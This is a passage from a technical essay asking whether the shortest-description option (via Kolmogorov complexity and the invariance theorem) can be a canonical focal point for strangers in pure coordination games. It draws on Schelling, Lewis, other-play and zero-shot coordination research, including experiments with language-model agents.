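# Simplicity priors, the choice of universal machine, and whether any convention is canonically simplest

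## The problem of matching choices, and the argument from simplicity

Suppose that two strangers must each write down a positive whole number. They cannot talk, and they win a prize if and only if they write the same number. The payoffs don't favour any number over another. One proposal is that each stranger should choose the simplest number, meaning the one with the shortest description. Algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics, makes this definition precise: it measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. But that length depends on the choice of computer, which causes most of the difficulty with the proposal.

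### Games of pure coordination

A *pure coordination game* is a game in which the players share one payoff and win only if their choices match. *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions* (2017) studies the simplest version, in which the players either all win or all lose. With two players and n options, the game is an n-by-n table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. If each player picks at random, with all options equally likely, they match with probability 1/n, which is 1/2 for heads or tails and 1/16 for picking a square on a four-by-four grid. Players can't use this method to choose among all the whole numbers, because no lottery gives every whole number the same chance.

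Every cell on the diagonal is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing only their own choice. Standard game theory does not pick one equilibrium out of the many. The philosopher David Lewis built his account of social convention on games of this kind in *Convention* (1969). A *convention* is one of several equally good ways of matching choices, and it works only if all players follow it. Driving on the right is the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) points out that eating and sleeping are also universal but are not conventions; most theories of convention require that some alternative would have worked just as well.

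Most conventions rest on agreement or precedent. If a telephone call drops and the original caller rings back, both parties have a precedent to follow the next time a call drops. The two strangers with their numbers have neither agreement nor precedent. Researchers who train artificial players for cooperative games call this situation *zero-shot coordination*, which means coordinating with a partner one has never trained or played with.

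People match their choices more often than they would by chance. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling reports trying the number game on an informal sample of respondents, two-fifths of whom wrote 1. He called such an option a *focal point*, meaning one that players tend to converge on without communicating because it stands out to them. An option can stand out without being the one people prefer. Schelling says that people asked only to pick a number choose 3, 7, 13, 100 and 1, and that 1 predominates only when they are trying to match others who are trying to match them. Lewis describes the salient option as the one that is unique in some conspicuous respect, and adds that it could be uniquely bad.

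Which choice stands out depends on who is choosing. Schelling's respondents agreed on the information booth at Grand Central Station as the place to meet a stranger in New York, and he suspected this had something to do with their living in New Haven. People lost on a circular plain may head for its centre, but only someone with mathematical training would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. Players with no shared city or schooling need a clue that depends on neither. In 1959, in an extreme case that Schelling mentions in a footnote, the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed listening for radio signals from another civilisation at 1420 megacycles, the emission line of neutral hydrogen, because every observer in the universe must know it.

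Simplicity seems to be another impersonal clue of this kind. Schelling lists it with prominence, uniqueness and precedent among the qualities that make people's expectations converge, and he saw its influence even when people could talk to each other. For example, governments considered many formulas for funding a postwar relief agency and settled on a flat 1 per cent of gross national product. But he did not define simplicity, and a proposal meant for strangers with nothing else in common can hardly leave its meaning to each person's taste.

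### How to measure a description

Ordinary language is a poor measure of simplicity. In *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, Bédard (2025) measures descriptions of numbers in syllables. "Fifty-two" takes three, "ten to the ten" takes four although it names a far larger number, and "the number's digits are" followed by the nine digits of 637,291,037 takes eighteen. There are only finitely many phrases of twenty syllables or fewer, so there must be a smallest number that none of them describes. But "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" describes that number in nineteen syllables, a contradiction known as Berry's paradox. The remedy is to replace English with a fixed computer and to count a program as a description of x only if it makes the computer print x and stop.

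Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this idea independently in the 1960s, from an interest in induction, information and randomness respectively. The programs are strings of bits, and it helps to require that they form a *prefix code*, a set of strings in which none is the beginning of another. Bédard's example is the set 0, 10, 110, 111. Anyone who receives the stream 0111010110 can read it from left to right and split it into 0, 111, 0, 10 and 110 without spaces or commas. Such a code obeys Kraft's inequality, which says that the sum of 2^(−l) over all the strings, where l is the length of each string, is at most 1. Each string corresponds to the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion starts with it. A string of length l gets an interval of width 2^(−l), and in a prefix code no two intervals overlap, so their widths add up to at most 1. Short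 descriptions are therefore scarce, since an option with a one-bit description takes half of the available space and leaves the other half for all the other options.

A toy machine shows how the measurement works. It accepts only those four programs, and it prints numbers.

| Program | Length in bits | Chance that coin tosses start with it | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
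| 110 | 3 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 111 | 3 | 1/8 | 1 |

The *description length* or *Kolmogorov complexity* of x on a machine U, written K_U(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x. Here K(1) = 1, K(2) = 2 and K(3) = 3, so the number 1 is simplest. Its *margin*, the difference between its description length and the next shortest, is one bit.

The toy machine can print only three numbers, but the theory uses a *universal machine*, which can run any program of any other computer once given a suitable prefix. The prefix describes the other computer, and the program for that computer follows. Since the two parts arrive as one stream of bits, the prefix has to mark its own end. One way to do this, given by Bédard, is to write as many zeros as the description has bits, then a 1, then the description, so that 101 becomes 0001101. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction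 without K-Complexity* uses a more compact version of this encoding to build its universal machine.

There are infinitely many universal machines, and description lengths depend on the *reference machine*, the one used to measure them. Even in the toy case, swapping the outputs of the programs 0 and 110 would make 3 the simplest number. For any two machines, though, an object's description lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the *translation constant*.

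The *Solomonoff prior* turns lengths into probabilities. Feed the reference machine a stream of fair coin tosses and ask how likely it is to output x. A program of length l turns up with probability 2^(−l), and so

P_U(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over all programs p that make U output x.

On the toy machine, P(1) = 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, P(2) = 1/4 and P(3) = 1/8. The prior favours simple things in the sense that a ten-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a twenty-bit one. On a universal machine, the probabilities sum to less than 1 because some programs run for ever and print nothing usable.

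Solomonoff wanted to use the prior to predict how a sequence of observations will continue. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) describes that version, in which the machine prints an ever-growing sequence and the sum runs over the minimal inputs that make the output start with x. Because sequences with shorter descriptions get more weight, many authors have read the construction as a formal Occam's razor. The version with halting programs is more convenient for choosing among finished options.

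The option with the shortest description can differ from the option with the highest prior. If one option has a single two-bit program and its rival has four three-bit programs, the first has the shorter description, but the second has twice the probability (1/2 against 1/4). On a universal machine with halting programs, the coding theorem keeps −log₂ P_U(x) within a constant of K_U(x), but that constant may be larger than the difference between options on a short list. Sterkenburg notes that in the sequence version, the correspondence fails even up to a constant. Players relying on simplicity would therefore have to settle which quantity to use. The argument below is about the shortest description.

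### The argument in five premises

The case for matching by simplicity runs as follows.

1. Capable reasoners who need to match prefer the option with the shortest description.
2. They measure description in the same way.
3. One option is uniquely shortest.
4. Each of them can find it.
5. Each expects the other to reason so.

Therefore they choose the same option.

Let A be the list of options. Premise (2) supplies one reference machine U for both players, and premise (3) supplies an option x* in A with K_U(x*) smaller than K_U(x) for every other x in A. By premise (4) both players can identify x*, and premises (1) and (5) give them a motive to choose it. The premises are of very different kinds, so a proof that settles one may not help with another.

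Premise (1) can be a claim about behaviour or a piece of advice. The claim that capable reasoners do lean towards short descriptions needs experiments. If the premise is advice, it needs an argument that players who follow it do at least as well as they would by using the other clues available. Schelling held his own theory to this standard for advice. In his view, the symbolic details of a game ought to influence players who want to play it correctly, and players who follow a theory of correct play must not do worse than people manage without it. A defender of simplicity has to show why players should follow it when precedent or the order of a list favours a different choice.

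The support for premise (2) has to be partly mathematical and partly philosophical. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) names the Solomonoff prior's dependence on the choice of universal machine as one of its two well-known problems. One could answer this problem by singling out a reference machine that every capable reasoner would adopt, or by proving that the differences between machines are too small to matter. The players can use different machines as long as both machines rank the same option first.

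Premise (3) is about a particular list on a particular machine, and calculation can in principle settle it. Description lengths are whole numbers of bits, so ties are possible. If m options tie for first place and the players choose among them at random, they match with probability 1/m. A *tie-breaking rule* ranks equally good strategies so that everyone who uses it chooses the same one, but the players must then share that rule as well. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that a theorist can guarantee a unique focal point only by assuming that the players share a measure of salience and conventions for breaking ties. Those assumptions correspond closely to premises (2) and (3).

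Premise (4) concerns what can be computed, and a proof based on Berry's paradox shows that no program computes K_U for every input. This is the other well-known problem on Neth's list. Suppose some program could compute K_U exactly. A slightly longer program could then go through the numbers in order, find the first whose shortest description exceeds a billion bits, and print it. If this second program is shorter than a billion bits, it is itself a shorter description of that number, which is a contradiction. If it is longer, a higher threshold gives the same contradiction. A player can still run many programs for a while and note the shortest one so far that prints each option. This gives upper bounds on K_U that improve with time, but two players who stop at different moments may rank different options as simplest. Premise (4) therefore needs either a computable substitute for K_U or a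 reason to think that rough estimates would agree on the simplest option.

The remaining issue is what the players expect of each other. Each stranger wants to write what the other writes, and neither cares about short descriptions for their own sake. If premise (1) describes a fixed habit, then premises (1) to (4) already produce a match, and premise (5) only explains why a player who reflects on the habit would keep it. If players prefer short descriptions as a means to matching, the argument depends much more on premise (5). Lewis explains how expectations could produce a match. If I expect you to go somewhere, expect you to expect me to go there, and so on for a few steps, each of these expectations gives me a reason to go there. He adds that when such expectations do produce a match, it does not matter whether anybody would really have picked the salient option as a last resort. Players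 could therefore match by expecting each other to prefer simplicity, even if neither does. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes having a preference from expecting others to have it. Its categories of players' reasons separate the answer that first comes to one's own mind from the answer most likely to come to the other player's.

The expectation need not be strong. Lewis calculates that, with two equally good options, a player should try for the first as soon as she is more than 50 per cent confident that her partner will, although very unequal payoffs can raise the threshold to 90 per cent or more. With many options and equal payoffs, x* need only be the partner's most likely choice, even if its probability is low. But Gilbert (1989) argues that rationality alone does not provide this expectation. On her view, an option's salience gives a rational player no reason to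 do her part in it, and people who are guided by salience are not reasoning at all. If she is right about salience, the same doubt applies to simplicity, and premise (5) would need evidence about what reasoners are actually like.

### A simple name and a simple rule

Premise (1) concerns the description of an option, which is easily confused with the description of a way of choosing. The two are hard to tell apart in the case of the number 1, because it has a very short name in most notations and is also the result of a very short rule, "take the smallest". Schelling was interested in the rule. He reasoned that there are too many favourite numbers for anybody to find the most favourite, so a player does better to ask which *rule of selection* would give an unambiguous result. "Take the smallest" does so because the positive whole numbers have a first member.

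The two differ if the options are 1013, 1000 and 997, in that order. In most programming languages, 1000 probably has the shortest description, as ten cubed, but "take the smallest" yields 997 and "take the first on the list" yields 1013.

Formally, a name for x is a program that prints x with no input, and the length of the shortest such program is K_U(x). A rule is a program that receives the whole list A as input and prints one member of it. The length of the shortest rule that prints x is the conditional description length, K_U(x | A). K_U(x | A) can be tiny when K_U(x) is huge. For example, "take the smallest" is a short rule even when every number in the list has a thousand patternless digits. The rule "take item number i" can pick any member of a list of n options and takes about log₂ n bits plus a fixed overhead, so with four options no choice needs more than two bits beyond the overhead.

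A rule can also coordinate two people when choosing an action by its name could not. After the dropped telephone call, each party can ring back or wait. If both choose the action with the shorter name, they both ring and get a busy signal, or they both wait. The rule "ring back if and only if you made the original call" is longer than either name, but it reconnects them. When both follow it, they act differently if their actions are described as ringing and waiting, but alike if described as following the rule. Lewis uses the example to show that whether two people "do the same thing" depends on how one describes their actions, and that no single description has a compelling claim to come first.

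"Choose the option with the shortest description" is itself a rule, and a fairly elaborate one, since a player must fix a reference machine before applying it. "Take the first on the list" is much shorter to state. A reasoner who valued simple rules might therefore ignore how simple the names are, and premise (1) in its usual form needs an argument against doing so. Her rule also requires both players to see the options in the same order. Schelling observed that when options have individual names but come in no particular order, players can use only the names to coordinate.

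## Symmetric options, and what is left for simplicity to decide

Players who share neither an order nor names for the options can base their choice only on the payoffs and the rules. Symmetry then limits how well any method of choosing can do. A preference for short descriptions could help only where the payoffs and rules leave more than one candidate.

### What follows from ignoring labels

A *relabelling* is a one-to-one renaming of the options that leaves the payoffs and rules unchanged. In a pure coordination game, any reshuffling of the options applied to both players is a relabelling, because they still win exactly when they match. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* defines a strategy as neutral if relabelling does not change it, and a pair of strategies as anonymous if it does not depend on which player is which. In the only pair that is both neutral and anonymous, both players choose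 uniformly at random.

To prove this, let p(a) be the probability that a player chooses option a. Swapping the names of any two options a and b leaves a neutral strategy unchanged, so p(a) = p(b). This holds for every pair, so all n probabilities are equal, and the players have only a 1/n chance of matching, the same as with random choice.

A player who randomises uniformly over n options matches with probability 1/n whatever the partner does. No strategy guarantees more, because if the partner also randomises uniformly, every choice matches with probability 1/n. With two options, neutral players can only toss a coin. *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (2026) has the same result for two actions, and finds that players who treat the actions alike can still coordinate if they can communicate.

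The result shows how much worse players do if they ignore labels, but it does not predict what people do. Players who ignored labels would do no better at picking the same side of a coin than at picking opposite sides, since the two games differ only in how one player's options are named. People do well at picking the same side because they choose heads.

Choosing the option with the shortest description also depends on how the options are named. Swapping the names of 1 and 637,291,037 doesn't change any payoff, but it changes which option has the shorter name. The argument from simplicity therefore works only if the players describe the options the same way, so that one player's 1 is also the other's 1. If they don't, short names can't help them, and only the simplicity of a rule or a plan still could.

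### One lever that pays less

Unequal payoffs can make one option stand out without any labels. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe two strangers who each pull one of ten levers. Nine of the levers pay 1 point if both players pull the same one, the tenth pays 0.9, and a mismatch pays nothing. Players who ignore labels must treat the nine alike. If each pulls the 0.9 lever with probability q and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, the expected payoff is

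0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9.

The value is largest at one end of the range, q = 1, where it is 0.9. At the other end, q = 0, it is 1/9, or about 0.11. Both players should therefore pull the lever that pays less. This lone lever beats the nine interchangeable ones whenever it pays more than 1/9.

The usual way to train artificial players for cooperative games is *self-play*, in which a learner practises with itself. In the lever game, the learner settles on one of the nine levers and earns a full point in training, but a separately trained partner has probably settled on another. Hu and colleagues propose *other-play*, which trains a policy (a plan for every situation) with randomly relabelled copies of itself. "Pull lever 3" then scores only 1/9, because the relabelled partner pulls each of the nine equally often. Relabelling never moves the 0.9 lever, so pulling it scores 0.9. In their experiment,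 independently trained other-play agents all coordinated on that lever, while self-play agents failed to coordinate with partners they had not trained with.

This game has no tie left to break, so simplicity has nothing to decide. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with colours where the same is true. Matching on yellow, blue or green earns 12, and matching on red earns 10. Players who respect the symmetry have only a one-in-three chance of matching if they choose among the three better colours, so they expect 4 from those and 10 from red. Even if the three payoffs were 11.9, 12 and 12.1, slight uncertainty about them might still be reason enough to choose red, an argument that Tewolde and colleagues take from the economist Eric van Damme. Without red, the players would be left with the one-in-three chance.

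### Two rounds and two equally good policies

Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is the best learning method that designers without common labels could agree on. Their proof tacitly assumed that a single policy is best. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed that this assumption can fail. They first formalized the absence of labels as a *label-free coordination game*, whose players are the designers of the agents. Each designer receives the same problem under a random relabelling and runs a learning algorithm on it, which produces a policy for every role. The policies are then translated back into common labels, and a team with one agent from each designer plays the original problem. The aim is to find one algorithm to recommend to all the designers.

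Their counterexample is the *two-stage lever game*, which has two levers and two rounds. A match scores 1, a mismatch scores −1, and after the first round each player sees which lever the other pulled. Nothing distinguishes the levers at first, so the players toss coins and match half the time. After a mismatch, they will mismatch again if both stay or both change, and neither has more reason to move than the other, so they can only toss coins again. After a match, they can both *repeat*, pulling the same lever again, or both *switch* to the other one. Either plan guarantees a match in the second round, so both policies have an expected score of 0 in the first round and ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 in the second.

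Other-play cannot choose between "repeat" and "switch" because it applies one relabelling to the whole game. Exchanging the names of the levers throughout leaves both policies unchanged, so each scores 0.5 against relabelled copies of itself. But a player who repeats will always mismatch a partner who switches, so their expected score is −0.5. If half of all agents learn each policy, random pairs average 0, the same as if they had tossed coins in both rounds.

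Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the same flaw affects larger games. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards, basic other-play agents scored about 8 points lower with independently trained partners than with the partners they trained with. Hu and colleagues' other-play algorithm may have been learning several incompatible policies, each optimal by the algorithm's own measure.

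### Adding a tie-breaking rule

Treutlein and colleagues address this by adding a tie-breaking rule to other-play. Because the designers share no labels, the rule must make equivalent choices in relabelled versions of a problem. They prove that other-play with such a rule is optimal in the label-free problem, and that when all designers use it, none gains by switching algorithms. Roughly, this is because random labels prevent any algorithm from averaging more than the best other-play score, and designers who all select the same policy reach that score.

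To implement this, each designer trains several policies with other-play and keeps the one that scores highest on a neural network with fixed random weights. The network reads a record of the game in which numbers replace the labels in order of appearance. Pulling the same lever twice is recorded as 0, 0, and changing levers as 0, 1. The scores are arbitrary, but every designer uses the same network, which gives them a shared way to choose.

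For the test, Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 policies on the two-stage game; 163 turned out to be of one kind and 157 of the other. They divided the policies into ten sets of 32, each representing one designer's candidates, and measured how well the policies chosen from different sets worked together. They repeated this with twenty different random networks as the tie-breaking rule.

| Candidates per designer | Average payoff with another designer's agent |
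|---|---|
| 1 (plain other-play) | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.48 |
| 8 or more | 0.50 |

With two candidates, about a quarter of designers happen to train only the policy that the rule ranks lower, so they cannot offer the higher-ranked one. With eight candidates, this almost never happens, and the payoff reaches its theoretical maximum.

Treutlein and colleagues think "repeat" is the reasonable policy, and suggest that designers might be able to justify it with a natural bias they all share, such as a bias towards simplicity. But their results give no sign that learners favour "repeat" by default. Training produced the two policies almost equally often, and only four of the twenty random networks ranked "repeat" higher. Designers who want "repeat" would therefore have to build in a preference for it.

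They are also dissatisfied with their own theorem. Research on zero-shot coordination aims to avoid arbitrary prior agreements, and a random network that every designer has a copy of is such an agreement. They would rather let designers share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds, though they admit that the boundary is vague. A simplicity rule seems to fall on both sides of it, because "prefer the simpler policy" is a high-level idea but the reference machine used to measure simplicity looks like an implementation detail.

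Some ties may be better left unbroken. In another game from Treutlein and colleagues, player 1 has an extra task in a third round, which has no bearing on the first two rounds but makes the players distinguishable. Under each optimal policy, one particular player changes levers after a mismatch. Since the players must also choose between "repeat" and "switch" after a match, there are four incompatible optimal policies. Training found all four, in shares from 16 to 44 per cent. Treutlein and colleagues consider the choice of player arbitrary and would prefer agents that toss coins after a mismatch, even though these would score lower on the label-free measure. Simplicity is not much help in choosing the player, since "player 1 changes" is about as simple as "player 2 changes".

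### More than two levers

The tie between "repeat" and "switch" occurs only with two levers. Treutlein and colleagues point out that with ten levers, players who have matched cannot consistently switch, because they would have nine levers to switch to. The calculation below extends their example to any number of levers, m, and gives another tie.

After a match, players who ignore labels can tell the shared lever from the rest, but they can't tell the rest apart. If each repeats with probability r and otherwise picks evenly among the m − 1 other levers, they match with probability

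r² + (1 − r)²/(m − 1).

With two levers, this equals 1 at both r = 1 and r = 0. With three or more, r = 0 gives at most 1/2, so "repeat" is the only optimum. Symmetry and payoff are enough to select it, without judging whether it is simpler.

After a mismatch, the players can each choose at random between the two levers they just pulled, which gives them a 1/2 chance of matching, or among the m − 2 levers that neither has pulled, which gives them a 1/(m − 2) chance.

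| Levers | Best plan after a match | Best plan after a mismatch | Chance of matching after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tie: repeat or switch | Toss coins | 1/2 |
| 3 | Repeat | Both take the untouched lever | 1 |
| 4 | Repeat | Tie: the two used levers or the two untouched ones | 1/2 |
| 5 or more | Repeat | Toss coins between the two used levers | 1/2 |

With three levers, a mismatch is useful because it leaves exactly one lever untouched. With four, it leaves two pulled and two untouched, so the players face a new tie between the pairs. If one player then chooses a pulled lever and the other an untouched one, they are certain to mismatch again. A preference for simple rules might not break this tie, because "a lever that somebody has pulled" and "a lever that nobody has pulled" are negations of each other and take about equally long to state.

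### Levers that change names between rounds

In the two-lever case, "repeat" looks simpler because it keeps something the same. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to question this kind of judgement. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

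A similar trick works with the levers. Suppose one player uses two other names for the Left and Right levers. "Leght" is Left in the first round and Right in the second, and "Rift" is Right in the first round and Left in the second. When she pulls Leght twice, her hand moves from Left to Right, so she calls this repeating and her partner calls it switching. Their descriptions are also reversed when she switches from one name to the other. We cannot tell from the payoffs which of them has the proper names, because the second round rewards only a match in that round.

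This illustration has precedents. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, consider players who meet repeatedly. After they coordinate once, their history fits staying put and alternating equally well, so one player may expect to stay while the other expects to alternate. Goyal and Janssen call this the projection problem, after Goodman, and raise it against Haller and Crawford (1990), who in *Learning How to Cooperate* allow players to maintain coordination either by repeating or by alternating. They conclude that players need to have some convention before they can learn another.

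Treutlein and colleagues provide a formal counterpart in an appendix, using a theory of choosing among equilibria that the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published in 1988. Writing the lever game in the form this theory uses allows the levers to be relabelled separately in each round. The levers in the second round then have no connection with those in the first, so players who respect the symmetries must randomise in both rounds, even with ten levers.

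| Relabellings that the players must respect | Two levers | Ten levers |
|---|---|---|
| None, because they share names | 2 | 2 |
| One for the whole game | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| A separate one for each round | 0 | −1.6 |

With three or more levers, symmetry selects "repeat" only if each lever keeps its identity from one round to the next. So this result also depends on a decision about relabelling.

The same issue affects a more recent training method that seems to make tie-breaking unnecessary. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) add a bonus for random behaviour to the training signal. They prove that, with a large enough bonus, an idealised version of training reaches the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy respects all the symmetries of the game. In Hanabi, the method gave the best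 scores to date between independently trained agents.

In the two-stage lever game, however, the single policy the method reaches can be neither "repeat" nor "switch". Suppose both players exchange the two levers in the second round only. This changes neither the payoffs nor the bonus, so it turns any end point of training into an end point. Since there is only one end point, the exchange must leave it unchanged, and the players must toss coins in the second round even after a match. The method makes the agents compatible by giving up what they could have gained from their shared history. This is an inference from the theorem, but Forkel and colleagues report a similar loss in a toy game, where a bonus large enough to make all training runs agree leads to a policy provably worse than the best symmetric one.

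One reply to the trick with the names is that a lever stays the same physical object overnight. This is a good reason to prefer the ordinary names, but the payoffs don't include this fact. The mathematical model includes it only because its author used one set of actions for both rounds. If the author had listed the second-round levers as new actions, the payoffs would be the same, but "repeat" would have no meaning.

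### Choosing by structure alone

Other researchers have looked for principles of choice that use only structure. Hykel Hosni and Jeff Paris studied two like-minded agents who want to pick the same item from a list but can't communicate. *Interpretation, Coordination and Conformity* (Hosni 2009) represents the options as rows of 0s and 1s. Both agents see the same table, except that the rows and columns may be in a different order and all the 0s and 1s may be swapped.

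The players first group any rows that such a transformation could swap without changing the table as a whole. Then they look for the smallest group. If several tie, they merge them, because a like-minded partner might have picked a different one, and look again. Once a single group is smallest, they choose a row at random from it.

Hosni's example is a table with the rows 0001, 0100, 0110, 1111 and 0010. Exchanging the two middle columns turns 0100 and 0010 into each other and changes no other row, so these two form a group. Each of the other three rows is alone in its group. Those three groups are equally small, so they merge into a group of three, which leaves the pair as the smallest group. Each player then tosses a coin between 0100 and 0010, and they match half the time.

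The players could have done better by looking for the constant row. Only 1111 has the same entry throughout, and this remains true under every permitted transformation, so they would have been certain to match. The procedure rejects 1111 because 0001 and 0110 are also unique, each for a different reason, and it has no way to rank the reasons. Hosni also states a theorem that generalizes the difficulty. Whenever the transformations leave a set of rows intact, some rule that respects the transformations selects exactly that set, so symmetry allows a rule that picks 0001 as well as one that picks 1111.

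Simplicity can help more here than in the two-stage lever game. "The constant row" is an obvious candidate for the shortest description of a unique row, and the players can use it without common labels. They would still have to agree on how to measure description length.

*Rational coordination with no communication or conventions* contains a more general result about win-or-lose games. It defines a way of choosing as structural if the names of the choices and players make no difference to it. No structural principle guarantees a win if every winning combination can become a losing one when each player swaps her choice for one with the same structural role. In all other games, a single structural rule guarantees a win. Each player encodes the game as a string of bits in every possible way, takes the string with the smallest binary value, and selects the first winning combination in it that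 such swaps cannot turn into a losing one.

That rule resembles choosing by shortest description and has a similar weakness, because a different encoding could change which combination wins. The paper calls structural rules that nobody has a reason to follow *structural conventions*. One example is to prefer choices that win against a prime number of the partner's choices. This rule doesn't depend on names, but no stranger would expect it.

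The paper also compares an "Occam razor principle" with reasoning by probability, using a game in which each player has three choices. One choice wins only with one particular choice of the partner's, and each of the other two wins with either of the partner's other two. A player who follows Occam's razor picks the first, because it belongs to the simplest way to win and the only unique one. A player who reasons by probability picks one of the other two, because each wins against two of the partner's three options instead of one. The players win if they both use the same principle and lose if they use different ones. At least one of the principles therefore isn't a requirement of pure rationality, and the paper adds that arguably neither is. This is a problem for premise (5) of the argument from simplicity, that each player expects the other to choose by simplicity. Even players who agree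 about what is simplest need a reason to expect this of each other when another sensible principle gives a different answer.

### Who decides which relabellings count

All of these arguments require first specifying which relabellings are permitted, and theorists have not all specified the same ones. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this with Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they don't. The game is not symmetric under John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 definition, which only allows exchanging the players, but it is symmetric under John Nash's 1951 definition, which also allows exchanging the sides of one player's coin.

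A wider class of relabellings rules out more conventions. In the lever game it ruled out a useful one, because separate relabellings for each round kept the players from using a match they had both seen. In other games a wider class helps. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) counts a renaming of actions and observations as a symmetry if it preserves policies' expected scores, even if it does not preserve the rules of the game. Agents trained with this wider class coordinated much better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with only the symmetries of the rules. But the method has to learn the renamings from existing policies, and its success depends heavily on the choice of policies. Treutlein and colleagues hope for an intermediate concept of symmetry that would make tie-breaking unnecessary without ruling out useful coordination, and they leave the search for one to others.

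Even with the right class, the players may have nothing to agree on. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) argues that when several objects remain symmetric, removing arbitrary conventions does not determine which one the agents should coordinate on. Its remedy is an extra signal of what both agents are attending to.

Language models face the opposite difficulty, because the descriptions they receive are full of labels. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave them a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other must guess which. The first player can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall and show the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Without an agreed code, the best plan is to remove the wall, for a net gain of 5. Gemini 3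 Pro identified any code as arbitrary, but then adopted "light on means cat" and justified it as the usual mapping. GPT-5.2 treated "light on means dog" as the natural convention.

Agents that wrote their strategies as computer code often tried to break the tie by sorting the words, but they did not agree on the order. Some put "on" before "off" and paired it with "cat", while others read off and on as 0 and 1 and paired "off" with "cat". Hayler and colleagues add that alphabetical order can reverse in translation, since "cat" comes before "dog" but *Hund* comes before *Katze*. Even a rule as simple as sorting gives different results to players who start from different descriptions.

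Hayler and colleagues then gave all the agents the same short instructions, which included a plain-language version of relabelling as a test for arbitrary conventions. The test was whether a different, equivalent convention could replace the one in use. With these instructions, the agents consistently removed the wall. But in games where players could have built a convention as they went along, the same instructions made the agents too cautious, and they kept to the safe option. According to the instructions, most policies rely on some convention, and the agent has to judge whether it is "arbitrary or essential", but the instructions don't define the difference further.

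## The invariance theorem, and what it leaves open for a short list of options

Suppose that the players share names for their options, so that both mean the same number by 1013. They still need a machine on which to measure description lengths, and premise (2) of the argument from simplicity assumes that they measure in the same way. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* raises this difficulty under the heading "Is complexity objective?" The usual answer is the *invariance theorem*, which limits the disagreement between two universal machines to a translation constant. Whether the theorem helps the players depends on how large the constant is compared with the differences in description length between their options.

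### The theorem and its proof

Take two universal machines, U and V. Let t(U, V), the translation constant for U imitating V, be the length of the shortest prefix that makes U run V's programs. To imitate U, V needs a prefix of its own, of length t(V, U), and the two lengths can be very different. The theorem is that, for every object x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + t(U, V) and K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + t(V, U).

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives a short proof. Let q be the shortest prefix that makes U imitate V, and let p be the shortest program for x on V. Then U prints x when it reads q followed by p. This program has t(U, V) + K_V(x) bits, so the shortest program for x on U cannot be longer than that. Exchanging U and V gives the other inequality.

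In programming terms, q is an *interpreter*, a program that runs programs written in another language. If an interpreter for V takes 800 bits on U, anyone who has a program for V can put those 800 bits in front of it and run it on U. The interpreter doesn't depend on x, so neither does the constant. The same step works for the Solomonoff prior. Each program p on V has a counterpart on U, q followed by p, with 2^(−t(U, V)) times the weight, and so

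P_U(x) ≥ 2^(−t(U, V)) × P_V(x).

A constant of ten bits therefore allows x to be 1,024 times less probable on U than on V.

Sterkenburg notes that Solomonoff had already indicated this invariance in his first paper on the subject. Kolmogorov made it his "fundamental theorem" in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968; first published in Russian in 1965). He proved it for the length of the shortest program that produces y given x. This version matters for coordination because the players can see the list of options.

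The proof requires a machine that, after reading a suitable prefix, treats the rest of its input as a program for another machine. A language can compute everything computable and still lack this property. The example in *turing complete vs turing universal* is the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function, including the data. A programmer can write V as a function and feed it translated 0s and 1s, but no prefix can force whatever follows to consist of translated bits. If she has to write out every bit as a function, the length added by translation grows with the program instead of staying constant. *Binary Lambda Calculus*, by Tromp, avoids this problem with a machine that reads a function from the front of a stream of bits and applies it to the rest of the stream. His language satisfies the theorem, and it is one of the few for which people have measured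 the constants.

### The order of the choices

The theorem applies to all objects once two machines are fixed. In a coordination game, the options are fixed first, and each player then chooses a machine to measure them with. Sterkenburg warns in a footnote that this order makes a great difference. As a sequence grows, its description lengths per bit on two fixed machines converge, and in that sense the choice of machine is inconsequential. But if the sequence is fixed and the two machines are chosen afterwards, the difference between its description lengths "can be literally anything". The same is true of the ratio between the probabilities that two Solomonoff priors give it.

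The difference is easier to see with the quantifiers written out:

- For all U and V there is a c such that, for all x, |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c. This is the theorem.
- There is a c such that, for all U, V and x, |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c. This is false.

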